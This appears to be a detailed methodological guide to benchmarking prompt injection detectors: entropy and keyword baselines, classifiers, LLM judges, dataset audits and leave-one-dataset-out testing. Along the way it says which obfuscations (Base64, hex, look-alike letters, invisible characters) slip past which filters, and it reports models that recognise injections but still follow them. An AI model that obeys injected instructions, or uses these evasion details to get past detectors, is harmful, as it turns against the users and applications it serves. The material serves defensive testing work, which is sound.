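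The entropy formula counts characters and ignores their order, so its result on disguised text is easy to predict. The table shows the entropy of the phrase "please summarise the attached report" after several rewrites, alongside the likely response of a perplexity filter.

| Version | Bits per character | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.64 | Low |
| Each letter swapped for another, one to one | 3.64 | High |
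| Reversed | 3.64 | High |
| Two of the four a's replaced with Cyrillic letters | 3.75 | Raised |
| Invisible character added after every character | 2.82 | High |
| Hexadecimal | 3.18 | High |
| Base64 | 4.70 | High |

A one-to-one substitution changes which characters appear but not how often, so the entropy stays the same. Digit-for-letter spelling also leaves the entropy unchanged if each digit always replaces the same letter and doesn't already occur in the text. Inserting the same invisible character after every visible one lowers the entropy, because half of the text is then one character.

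Hexadecimal encoding also lowers entropy here, although the result looks random to a person. Entropy can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of different characters available, so the limit is 4 bits for hexadecimal, which uses 16 characters, and 6 bits for Base64, which uses 64 apart from the padding sign. Longer passages of English usually have a little over 4 bits, so a threshold high enough to pass English will also pass hexadecimal.

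String length also limits what an entropy filter can flag. A 16-character string has at most 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character. With a threshold of 4.5 bits, the filter can't flag any string of 22 characters or fewer.

Among common disguises, an entropy filter is useful mainly against long stretches of Base64 and similar encodings. It is almost useless against letter substitution, look-alike letters and hexadecimal, and it cannot detect rewording. It can also falsely flag embedded images, access keys and ordinary Chinese paragraphs, whose entropy can exceed 6 bits because Chinese has thousands of characters.

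An entropy filter is still worth running on an obfuscation benchmark. If most of the attacks are long Base64 strings and the benign inputs are English sentences, it may separate the two completely. The tester should report results for each type of obfuscation, so that a new detector gets credit only where it beats the entropy filter.

### Keyword rules and decoders

The usual rule-based baseline is a list of phrases or search patterns. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, evaluated one at the recruitment company Indeed, where job applicants hide instructions in their résumés to influence automated screening. The rule flagged any résumé that contained an exact match for one of 35 phrases. It raised no false alarms, but caught only 0.2% of the synthetic injections, most of which were disguised, and 36.9% of those written by real applicants. Real applicants often copy stock phrases,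 so a rule that catches almost nothing on a synthetic benchmark can still be a reasonable baseline in practice.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared the components of three open-source tools on 11,000 attempts to make an application reveal its instructions, plus 1,000 benign prompts. One tool's search patterns caught 25% of the attacks, and another's list of known phrases caught 33% with no false alarms. Both missed attacks that used the word "disobey" because neither contained it. The rules in *Beyond Pattern Matching* caught about 92% of injections that explicitly told the model to override its instructions, but only about 37% of subtler ones worded like legitimate requests. A rule baseline therefore shows how much of a test consists of stock phrases.

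Decode-then-scan is the natural baseline for any detector said to handle disguised text. The tester strips invisible characters, turns look-alike letters back into ordinary ones, decodes anything that looks encoded, and runs an existing detector on both the original and the result. In the RAPIDS figures, a small classifier that Augey and colleagues had trained on résumés caught 98.8% of undisguised synthetic injections, 84.1% of those in a simple letter-substitution cipher and 17.3% of those in Base64. If a decoder recovered every Base64 injection correctly, the classifier should catch nearly 98.8% of them.

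If a new detector catches 90% of the same Base64 attacks, it greatly improves on 17.3%, but the old detector might do better with a standard decoding function in front of it. This baseline can also raise more false alarms, because the detector checks every extra version of a text, so the tester should measure the FPR with the decoder switched on.

### Existing classifiers

Readers most expect off-the-shelf detectors as baselines, but papers often name only the model, which isn't enough to reproduce the result. Gakh and Bahsi found that two of their tools used the same classifier, ProtectAI v2, with different thresholds and different ways of feeding it text.

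| Tool and setting | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, text split into sentences | 100% | 15.7% |
| LLM Guard, whole text | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil, threshold 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Vigil, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% |

A new detector that caught 98% of these attacks at a 3% FPR would look better or worse than "ProtectAI" depending on which row it was compared with. LLM Guard also fixes its threshold at 0.92 and returns only 0 or 1, so testers who need another threshold have to run the underlying model directly.

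Existing detectors miss different kinds of attack, so one is rarely enough as a baseline. Biswas counted misses by category of indirect injection, with 30 attacks per category. ProtectAI v2 missed 24 of the 30 attacks that asked for misinformation, and Prompt Guard 2 missed three. On attacks that asked for encoded output, ProtectAI v2 missed 17 and Prompt Guard 2 missed 22. A developer who compared a new detector only with ProtectAI v2 could easily report a large gain on misinformation that another free detector already provides.

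These classifiers are also fast. In the PVDetector tests, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 each took about 0.05 seconds per input. Perplexity took 0.11 seconds, and JailGuard, which runs the model on altered copies of the input and compares the responses, took 12.4 seconds. The Google researchers note that perplexity could add almost no computation if the application reused probabilities that its main model already calculates.

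### A language model as judge

A general language model can act as a detector if its prompt describes prompt injection and asks whether a text contains an injection. This needs no training data, and current models do it well enough that the case for a specialised detector should include a comparison with a general model. Performance depends heavily on the model. When Gakh and Bahsi gave two OpenAI models the same judging prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 91% of the attacks but flagged 50% of the benign prompts, while GPT-4o caught 87% and flagged 2%.

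The wording of a judge's prompt also affects its detection rate. The Google researchers tried three descriptions of prompt injection with the same model, and the detection rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%. A single hastily written prompt is therefore a weak baseline, and researchers who use a judge should publish the prompt and report how many versions they tried.

The judge reads the suspect text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, GPT-3.5 sometimes followed the injected instructions and returned a phrase where the software expected a score, which caused an error. GPT-4o resisted these attacks, but text that imitated the layout of the judging prompt could mislead both models. Gakh and Bahsi blame the prompt's design, which didn't keep the suspect text separate, and don't expect a better model alone to fix the problem.

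A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents carrying out a task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Running the judge as a separate step may therefore protect even a model that can recognise the attack itself.

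#### CourtGuard

In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce a judge's false alarms by having one copy of the model argue that the input is an injection and another argue that it is benign. A third copy reads both arguments and decides. They compared this with a single judge on three small models that can run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 entries from the LLMail-Inject competition, and the harmless inputs were 330 sentences from NotInject.

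| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, court | Harmless flagged, single judge | Harmless flagged, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (8B) | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, the court raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Raising any detector's threshold has the same effect, so we can't tell from these two rows whether the debate improves the judgement or only makes the judge less likely to flag. The comparison is cleaner with Phi-4-mini, where both versions flagged three of the 330 harmless sentences and the court caught more attacks. On another dataset, however, the court version of Phi-4-mini caught 32% of jailbreaks against 48% for the single judge, with a slightly lower false-positive rate (3.2% against 5.4%).

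Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. They adjusted the prompts for Gemma and reused them for the other two models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. They note that a local language model can take several seconds per input, compared with about 0.02 seconds for Sentinel, a small trained classifier.

### Résumé screening with every kind of baseline

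RAPIDS is unusual in comparing rules, existing classifiers, language-model judges and a new detector on the same items. Augey and colleagues further trained Sentinel-v2, a public injection detector, on résumés with synthetic injections. They then built a cascade in which the trained Sentinel checks every résumé and passes only the suspicious ones to GPT-5-mini for a final decision. They tested each method on synthetic injections and on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained injections.

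| Method | Synthetic injections caught | Real injections caught (of 168) | Real harmless résumés flagged (of 1,777) | Average time | Model fees per million résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 35 phrases | 0.2% | 62 | 0 | – | – |
| ProtectAI v2 | 7.6% | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Sentinel-v2 as released | 2.1% | 3 | 6 | – | – |
| Sentinel-v2 after training | 94.9% | 149 | 10 | 0.03 s | None |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 99.0% | 166 | 7 | 2.4 s | $389 |
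| GPT-5 as judge | 99.8% | 167 | 7 | 5.3 s | $2,236 |
| Cascade | 98.1% | 165 | 3 | 0.12 s | $14 |

The cascade nearly matches the judges while taking far less time and money, because the trained Sentinel has a low false positive rate. At the threshold the researchers chose, it forwarded only 3.5% of harmless résumés to GPT-5-mini. Each résumé therefore takes 0.029 seconds plus 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's 2.4 seconds, or about 0.12 seconds on average. Forwarding so few résumés also cuts the fee from $389 to $14. The slowest 1% of résumés still take more than three seconds.

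The cascade also can't catch attacks that its first stage misses. On Base64 injections it caught 83.6% whichever model made the final decision, while GPT-5-mini on its own caught 99.1%. Augey and colleagues suggest spending part of the savings on sending the judge a random sample of the résumés that Sentinel passes.

An LLM classifier picked out suspected injections in the real résumés before people reviewed them, so attacks that language models tend to miss had less chance of entering the set. This probably favours the judges. The injections that the trained Sentinel missed were short and undisguised, a kind that obfuscation benchmarks leave out. GPT-5-mini missed the sentence "Just Hire Me", which might be a sincere plea or an instruction to the software.

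Three false alarms in 1,777 is also a worse rate than it looks, because injections are rare. If 0.01% of résumés contained injections, the lowest share that Augey and colleagues consider likely, the cascade would raise about 17 false flags for every correct one.

### Making the comparison fair

Every method has to run on the same items in the same form. The models in *BrowseSafe++* caught about 14 to 16 percentage points fewer injections when they received web pages as Markdown, even though the conversion kept the whole injection. If the new detector reads the original page and the baseline reads a converted copy, part of the difference between their scores comes from the conversion.

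Methods also have to be compared at the same FPR. The PVDetector evaluation set thresholds the same way for several baselines but used ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 as released. In the main test, neither classifier flagged any benign queries, and Prompt Guard 2 missed up to 98.7% of one kind of attack. PVDetector's FPR was between 0.3% and 2.7%. Lower thresholds would have let the two classifiers catch more attacks without exceeding PVDetector's FPR, though the published figures don't show how many more.

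A baseline that answers only yes or no, such as a phrase list or most judges, has no threshold to adjust. The tester can instead adjust the new detector until its false-positive rate matches the baseline's, then compare detection rates. For example, if a judge flags 2% of benign inputs, the tester would set the new detector to flag 2% as well.

A combined score such as F1 can still favour detectors that flag too many harmless inputs. Gakh and Bahsi's test had 11 attacks for every benign prompt, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.96. They noticed this and chose a version of the score that gives precision far more weight. Among the language-model judges in *BrowseSafe++*, a higher F1 generally came with a higher false-positive rate, so ranking by F1 would favour models that block more harmless pages.

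#### Tuning the baseline

Developers spend weeks adjusting their own detector and often run the baselines with default settings. RAPIDS shows how much training a baseline can matter. The released version of Sentinel-v2 caught 2.1% of the synthetic injections, and it caught 94.9% after training on résumé data, which took less than an hour and cost one or two dollars. The same training raised the F1 of Defender-Large, another public detector, from 0.63 to 0.94. The abstract correctly reports that the trained Sentinel, with an F1 of 0.97, beats the best off-the-shelf detector by more than 50%. But most of the gain came from the training data, since Defender-Large came within 0.03 of Sentinel's F1 after the same training.

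A fair test uses the same training data for every trainable baseline, sets every threshold on the same validation set, and tries a similar number of prompts for each judge. The chosen baseline can still fail on new data. With thresholds set to detect 99% of the synthetic injections, the trained Defender-Large flagged 11% of harmless synthetic résumés and 67% of harmless real ones, while Sentinel flagged 2.8% and 3.5%. Defender-Large would have looked like a reasonable choice from the synthetic results alone.

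#### Testing each part of a defence

Most new defences combine several parts, and an ablation shows what each part contributes. The tester adds or removes one part at a time and resets the threshold each time so that every version has the same FPR. In this invented example, a developer adds a decoder and a perplexity filter to an existing classifier and allows a 1% FPR.

| Version | Plain injections caught | Disguised injections caught |
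|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 70% | 20% |
| Classifier and decoder | 70% | 66% |
| Classifier, decoder and perplexity filter | 67% | 67% |

The full defence catches 67% of disguised attacks, compared with 20% for the old classifier, and the decoder accounts for nearly all of the gain. The perplexity filter adds one percentage point on disguised attacks but loses three on plain ones, because its false alarms use up part of the 1% false-alarm allowance and the classifier's threshold has to rise. If few real attacks are disguised, the developer should leave the filter out.

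When two parts of a defence catch the same attacks, the one the tester adds first gets the credit for them. *WAInjectBench* found that combining text detectors helped a lot on malicious emails and messages but only slightly on some other attacks, where the best single detector already caught most of what the others did. Testing each part alone, and also testing the full defence with each part removed in turn, reveals this overlap.

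## Testing on full injection datasets

Evaluations of detectors tend to use the same few public datasets. The table describes eight of them. Most of its figures come from HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), an audit by a security company that develops its own detector, and from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Damianakis and Psounis supply the counts of distinct attacks, and Shire and Kim quote the Tensor Trust figures. A dash means that these sources count only the dataset's attacks.

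| Dataset | Size | Kind | Source of the text | Benign share | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 662 prompts | Direct | A software company's collection, with translations | 60% | Mostly attempts to provoke political bias |
| SPML | 12,541 distinct attacks | Direct | Chatbot system prompts paired with user prompts | – | No labels for the technique used |
| Qualifire | 5,000 prompts | Direct | A company's benchmark, mostly English | 60% | One label covers injections and role-play jailbreaks |
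| safe-guard | 10,296 prompts | Direct | A public collection | About 70% | Researchers disagree on whether it is an injection or a jailbreak set |
| HackAPrompt | 602,000 entries | Direct | A public competition | Unknown | No labels; many attacks seek one fixed phrase |
| Tensor Trust | Over 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences | Direct | An online game | – | Attackers pursue the game's goals |
| BIPIA | Depends on the tester | Indirect | Instructions inserted into emails, tables, code and other text | 5% in Fomin's version | Many inserted instructions are harmless |
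| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Indirect | Instructions planted in tool responses | None | Only 62 distinct attacker instructions |

Tests on the same named dataset can use different inputs. BIPIA is a kit for inserting instructions into other text, so its size depends on how the tester uses it. Fomin built 15,000 inputs with it. Biswas built 210 attacks and used 778 documents without an injection as benign inputs. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) used 125 samples in *Gate AI*, a report on their own detector. These three sets of BIPIA results may therefore have little in common, and testers should publish the exact items they used.

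### Why a large dataset can be a weak test

HackAPrompt is the largest set in the table, but HiddenLayer advises against using it. Many of its entries try to make a model print "I have been PWNED", so a detector could do well by recognising attempts to get that phrase. The entries also have no labels, and some aren't attacks. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) dropped very short entries, such as "Hello!", and everything above the competition's eighth level, where few attempts succeeded and most were unintelligible. These rules are rough, because a short text can be an attack and a detector might still need to flag a failed one.

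Competition data generally includes submissions that are not working injections. Damianakis and Psounis found that only 2.2% of 196,196 distinct submissions to two competitions achieved their goal, and *LLMail-Inject* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell which submissions contain an injection.

Many large datasets also shrink after deduplication. Damianakis and Psounis loaded 868,374 records from twenty public datasets, and 48.8% were exact duplicates. One family of datasets went from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Some datasets reuse others. HiddenLayer describes a set of 535,000 rows that repackages HackAPrompt and another of the same size that combines several public sets. Adding these to a test gives it more rows but few new attacks.

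InjecAgent combines each of its 62 attacker instructions with 17 situations, giving 1,054 cases. If results for the same instruction have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.5 = 9, so the cases give about as much information as 117 independent ones.

### Choosing data that covers the deployment

The choice of data should start from the application. The tester lists every route by which untrusted text reaches the model and notes the format, the language and what an attacker could gain from each. A public chatbot receives attacks from its own users, so Qualifire and *SPML Dataset* (Sharma, Gupta and Grossman, 2024) are reasonable starting points. *SPML Dataset* also includes the system prompt that each attack targets. An assistant that reads email needs injections placed inside emails, which BIPIA can provide. An agent that calls tools needs injections inside tool responses,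 as in InjecAgent.

Two indirect injection datasets can still test different things. Biswas decided against adding LLMail-Inject to the BIPIA tests because its attacks mostly try to trigger unauthorised tool calls, while the BIPIA attacks in the study change what the model writes. A single miss rate for both would not have accurately described either. LLMail-Inject also has no matching benign set.

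Some detectors also can't take all of a dataset's inputs. InjecAgent's inputs include descriptions of the tools an agent can call, and Fomin reports no InjecAgent results for Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard because neither can receive those descriptions. Leaving these results out is better than counting every case as a miss. A developer who plans to run one of these detectors only on tool responses should test it the same way.

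Public data will leave gaps, and it helps to list them. Goehausen and Sousa's list includes documents longer than about 8 kilobytes, instructions that sit in an agent's memory and take effect later, and legal, clinical and financial text. HiddenLayer expects the most harmful attacks on a real system to be specific to its field and harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic than anything in a public collection. The company sells this kind of testing, but its point is sound. Testers can fill some gaps by planting harmless instructions in copies of the application's own documents.

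### Preparing the data

#### Separating injections from jailbreaks

Many injection datasets also contain jailbreaks and plain requests for harmful content. A detector's catch rate can vary so much between these types that the mix determines its overall score. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. It would score about 90% on a test with nine harmful requests for every indirect injection, and about 34% if the proportions were reversed.

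An injection overrides a developer's or user's instruction, so a tester needs the system prompt as well as the attack to identify one. For example, "Reply only in French" is an ordinary request to a general assistant but an override if the developer's prompt requires English. SPML includes the system prompts, so a tester can check whether an input conflicts with them. Where a dataset has only the user's text, the tester can sort the items into likely injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests, and report a detection rate for each.

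#### Auditing the labels

Many attacks in BIPIA's full set are requests such as recommending a book, which a detector could reasonably score as harmless. When Biswas ran the detectors on the full set, the attacks scored about the same on average as the benign documents. The misses looked serious because the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Biswas dropped the categories of harmless requests and kept 60 attacks that insert scams or misinformation and 150 "hijack" attacks that change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in emoji or Base64.

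The dropped items may not have been mislabelled. An instruction in an email that makes the model recommend a book, when the user asked for a summary, fits the usual definition of an injection. The line between harmless instructions and attacks is also unclear, since Biswas gives translating a response as an example of a harmless instruction but keeps translation among the hijack attacks. A tester who drops such items is deciding that the detector only needs to catch some injections, and should publish the results with and without them.

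Few researchers check the labels in datasets they reuse. Shire and Kim audited their hard benign prompts but accepted the source labels for injections. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) removed duplicates from the deepset data but kept its original labels. If 5% of the prompts labelled as attacks are harmless, a perfect detector would score only 95% on them. A basic audit would repeat Shire and Kim's blind two-person check on a random sample from each source and class.

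Attack-type labels need more caution. Shire and Kim's reviewers almost always agreed on whether a prompt was benign, but two annotators who sorted 150 attacks into six types agreed on only about 81% of them. A tester could discard every item the annotators disagree on, but this removes the hard cases. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) set aside the 5% of items with disputed labels, most of them on the border of its "suspicious" class. The test included only six items from that class, and the detector identified one of them.

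#### Removing near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Goehausen and Sousa break each text into overlapping runs of five characters and compare the runs. The Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. If each text has 100 distinct runs and they share 90, the similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. Goehausen and Sousa treat texts above about 0.8 as near-duplicates. The same search can also find prompts that one dataset labels benign and another labels an attack.

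This method misses paraphrases and translations. The deepset data includes translated prompts, and deepset had to keep each prompt and its translation on the same side of the split. The method can also miss a familiar attack in a new document. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* compared its training and test texts and found no near-duplicates; the highest similarity was 0.39. But the same attack templates appeared in both parts by design, so the detector could have learned them. Damianakis and Psounis deal with this by replacing the attacker's specific request with a placeholder where they can, then comparing the templates.

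#### Checking for overlap with the training data

An outside tester also has to find out what data the detector was trained on. deepset trained a detector on 546 of the 662 prompts in its own dataset. Testing it on all 662 mostly measures how well it memorized its training data. Only the other 116 prompts are suitable for testing, and they are too few for a precise result.

Overlap can also come from the language model underneath a detector. Goehausen and Sousa think the deepset, safe-guard and BIPIA data almost certainly appear in the text used to pretrain modern models. This is probably less serious than overlap with labelled training examples, because pretraining doesn't teach the model which texts to flag, but it still makes the texts familiar. If a vendor doesn't publish its training data, the tester can write new attacks after the detector's release and compare the detection rates on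 those attacks and on public data of the same kind.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Even without duplicates, items in a dataset share a layout, a range of topics and the habits of the people or models that wrote them. Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measured how much detectors benefit from these similarities. He used 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs in total, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, password-extraction attempts and benign text. His main detector was a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message.

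Fomin first tested the probe with five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the inputs into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the six datasets that come with official test sets. In both cases, the probe had trained on other items from the datasets it was tested on.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage:

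1. Set aside one whole dataset, including its official training and test parts.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Run it on the dataset set aside and save the scores.
4. Return that dataset, set aside the next one and train again from scratch. Repeat until each dataset has had a turn.
5. Report the result for each dataset, as well as the result for all the saved scores together.

A tester who tunes a threshold should do so in the second step, using only the training datasets. Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the main accuracy figures. Fomin also merged two datasets because they used the same password prompt, which left 17 rounds of training.

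The AUC fell to 0.912. Probes on three other models also did worse than cross-validation had suggested.

| Model the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The drop varied widely between datasets. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

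| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and benign text) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safe-guard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When Fomin left the Enron emails, which are all benign, out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. The small drop on safe-guard may mean that other datasets in the collection resemble it. Fomin warns that the method understates the gap when datasets were made in the same way. In support of this, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell to 44.6% when Fomin removed both datasets of them from training, compared with 71.1% when only one was missing.

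Results also didn't carry over between models. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in the held-out InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The overall AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scores may be scaled differently, which could explain part of the drop. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Scale differences between probes don't affect the AUC for individual datasets, but it still ranged from 0.994 on safe-guard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

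### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text. A detector could classify every input from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. For example, it could learn that texts laid out like Enron emails are benign without learning anything about injections.

To see whether this was possible, Fomin trained a classifier to name the source dataset from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many separate features in the hope that each represents one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With the raw values, it was right 89.1% of the time.

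Fomin then looked for features that the detector relied on only because of a particular dataset. Each feature has a weight in the full detector and a new weight each time a dataset is left out. Dividing the new weight by the full one, and taking the lowest result, gives the feature's "retention":

r = min over datasets of (weight with that dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

If leaving out one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, the feature's retention is 3%. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma. The exact share means little because it depends on the cut-off. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

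Removing all 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the internal values that best identified the datasets, which raised accuracy on the LLMail-Inject emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

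The drop may also occur because the datasets contain different kinds of attack, so leaving one out removes examples the detector needs. The experiments don't fully separate this explanation from shortcut learning. In either case, a cross-validation score is a poor predictor of performance on new data.

A tester can reduce the opportunity for shortcuts by taking attacks and benign inputs from the same sources, for example by using the same documents with and without an injected instruction. Training a classifier to predict each input's source is a quick way to check whether the datasets are still easy to tell apart.

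### Existing detectors on the same collection

Fomin also ran several existing detectors on the collection without retraining them. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B with a short prompt. The last two rows show the Llama probe at two thresholds, with each dataset left out in turn.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmful requests caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
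| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 7.1% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| deepset's detector | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 64.7% | 3.7% |

Most of these detectors miss more than half of the indirect injections. deepset's detector catches nearly all of them, but it also flags most benign text. ProtectAI v2 flags 0% of harmful requests, which isn't a fault in an injection detector because those requests contain no injection.

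The probe looks best on indirect injections, but it has a higher false positive rate than most of the other detectors, so Fomin compared them at equal rates. At Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. Fomin lists beating Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks as one of the paper's contributions, but Prompt Guard 2 did better at equal false positive rates.

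The judge's results depended heavily on its prompt, as in the Google researchers' tests. Fomin tried four versions of the prompt on 10,054 indirect injections and benign inputs.

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

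The "security analyst" version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, so it would be useless for an email assistant. A fifth version asked the model to reason step by step, but the model reached its output limit before giving a verdict. A larger judge would probably do better.

### Keeping the threshold fixed when the attacks change

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining, which an outside tester can't do with a finished product. The tester can instead set the threshold on one dataset and keep it fixed for the others. Biswas did this with ProtectAI v2, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, setting each threshold for a 1% false positive rate on deepset's benign prompts and then using it on other kinds of input. The middle columns show the share of attacks that each detector missed.

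| Detector | deepset | Jailbreaks | Indirect, scams and misinformation | Indirect, hijack | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

All four detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most hijack attacks. The false positive rate also varied by dataset. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of deepset's benign prompts but 39.7% of harmless BIPIA documents.

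Biswas then reset the thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on the documents themselves. The larger Prompt Guard 2 now missed 96.0% of hijack attacks, and ProtectAI v2 missed 99.3%, because they ranked the documents poorly. ProtectAI v2's AUC on these attacks was 0.42, so it tended to score harmless documents above documents with an injection. The judge had an AUC of 0.91 but flagged almost no documents, so a lower threshold should catch many more attacks. A tester who sees a high miss rate on new data should check the AUC to find out whether the detector ranks documents poorly or its threshold is too high.

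#### Calibration

A detector's score often looks like a probability. If the scores are well calibrated, about ten in every 100 inputs scored 0.1 are attacks. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups inputs into bands by score and averages the difference between each band's average score and its actual share of attacks, giving more weight to bands with more inputs.

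When attacks are rare, a detector can look well calibrated by giving everything a low score. On a test of 60 scam and misinformation attacks and 778 benign documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an overall error of 60 ÷ 838, or 0.072. With the 150 hijack attacks instead, that detector would have an error of 0.162, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 had 0.159.

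Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, using a "severity" score that averages 1 minus the detector's score over all misses. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure. Part of that follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 for the three classifiers. A miss is a score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004 the severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the average score on missed attacks was also two to thirty times lower than the threshold. If so, sending borderline scores to a human reviewer would recover few of the misses.

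About 41% of the indirect injections worked on a small Qwen model with no other defence. The injections that the two larger classifiers missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. However, the inputs all came from BIPIA and were much shorter than most real documents, with a median of 19 tokens.

### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

Published results often use a different threshold for each dataset, although a deployed detector usually has only one. Goehausen and Sousa instead chose a single threshold for their detector, Gate, and tested it on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They picked the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept the overall false positive rate at or below 1%. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of benign inputs. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 98.9% and flagged 4.2%.

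The choice of threshold made a large difference on some datasets. On BIPIA, Gate's F1 was 80.2% with the shared threshold and 91.9% with a threshold chosen to raise no false alarms on BIPIA itself. Reporting only the tuned figure would overstate a customer's F1 by almost 12 points, although with 125 samples neither figure is precise.

Goehausen and Sousa appear to have chosen the shared threshold using the same held-out predictions they report results on, so the 1.0% partly reflects that choice. The effect is probably small, because they chose only one threshold and had thousands of samples.

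The evaluation used two versions of five-fold cross-validation. The main version assigned rows to folds at random, keeping the proportion of attacks equal. The grouped version kept near-duplicates and pieces of the same long prompt in the same fold, so that related rows never appeared in both training and test data. The difference in F1 between the two is a useful estimate of how much the detector gains from near-copies. The published headline figures come from the random version, but the grouped version would be the safer choice because it removes that advantage.

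They also shuffled the labels, compared them with the detector's existing predictions and found agreement no better than chance. Shuffled labels are unrelated to any predictions, so even a detector that had memorised the test would pass this check. The check is informative only if the developers retrain the detector on the shuffled labels. Goehausen and Sousa say their software can do this but that it isn't part of the routine check.

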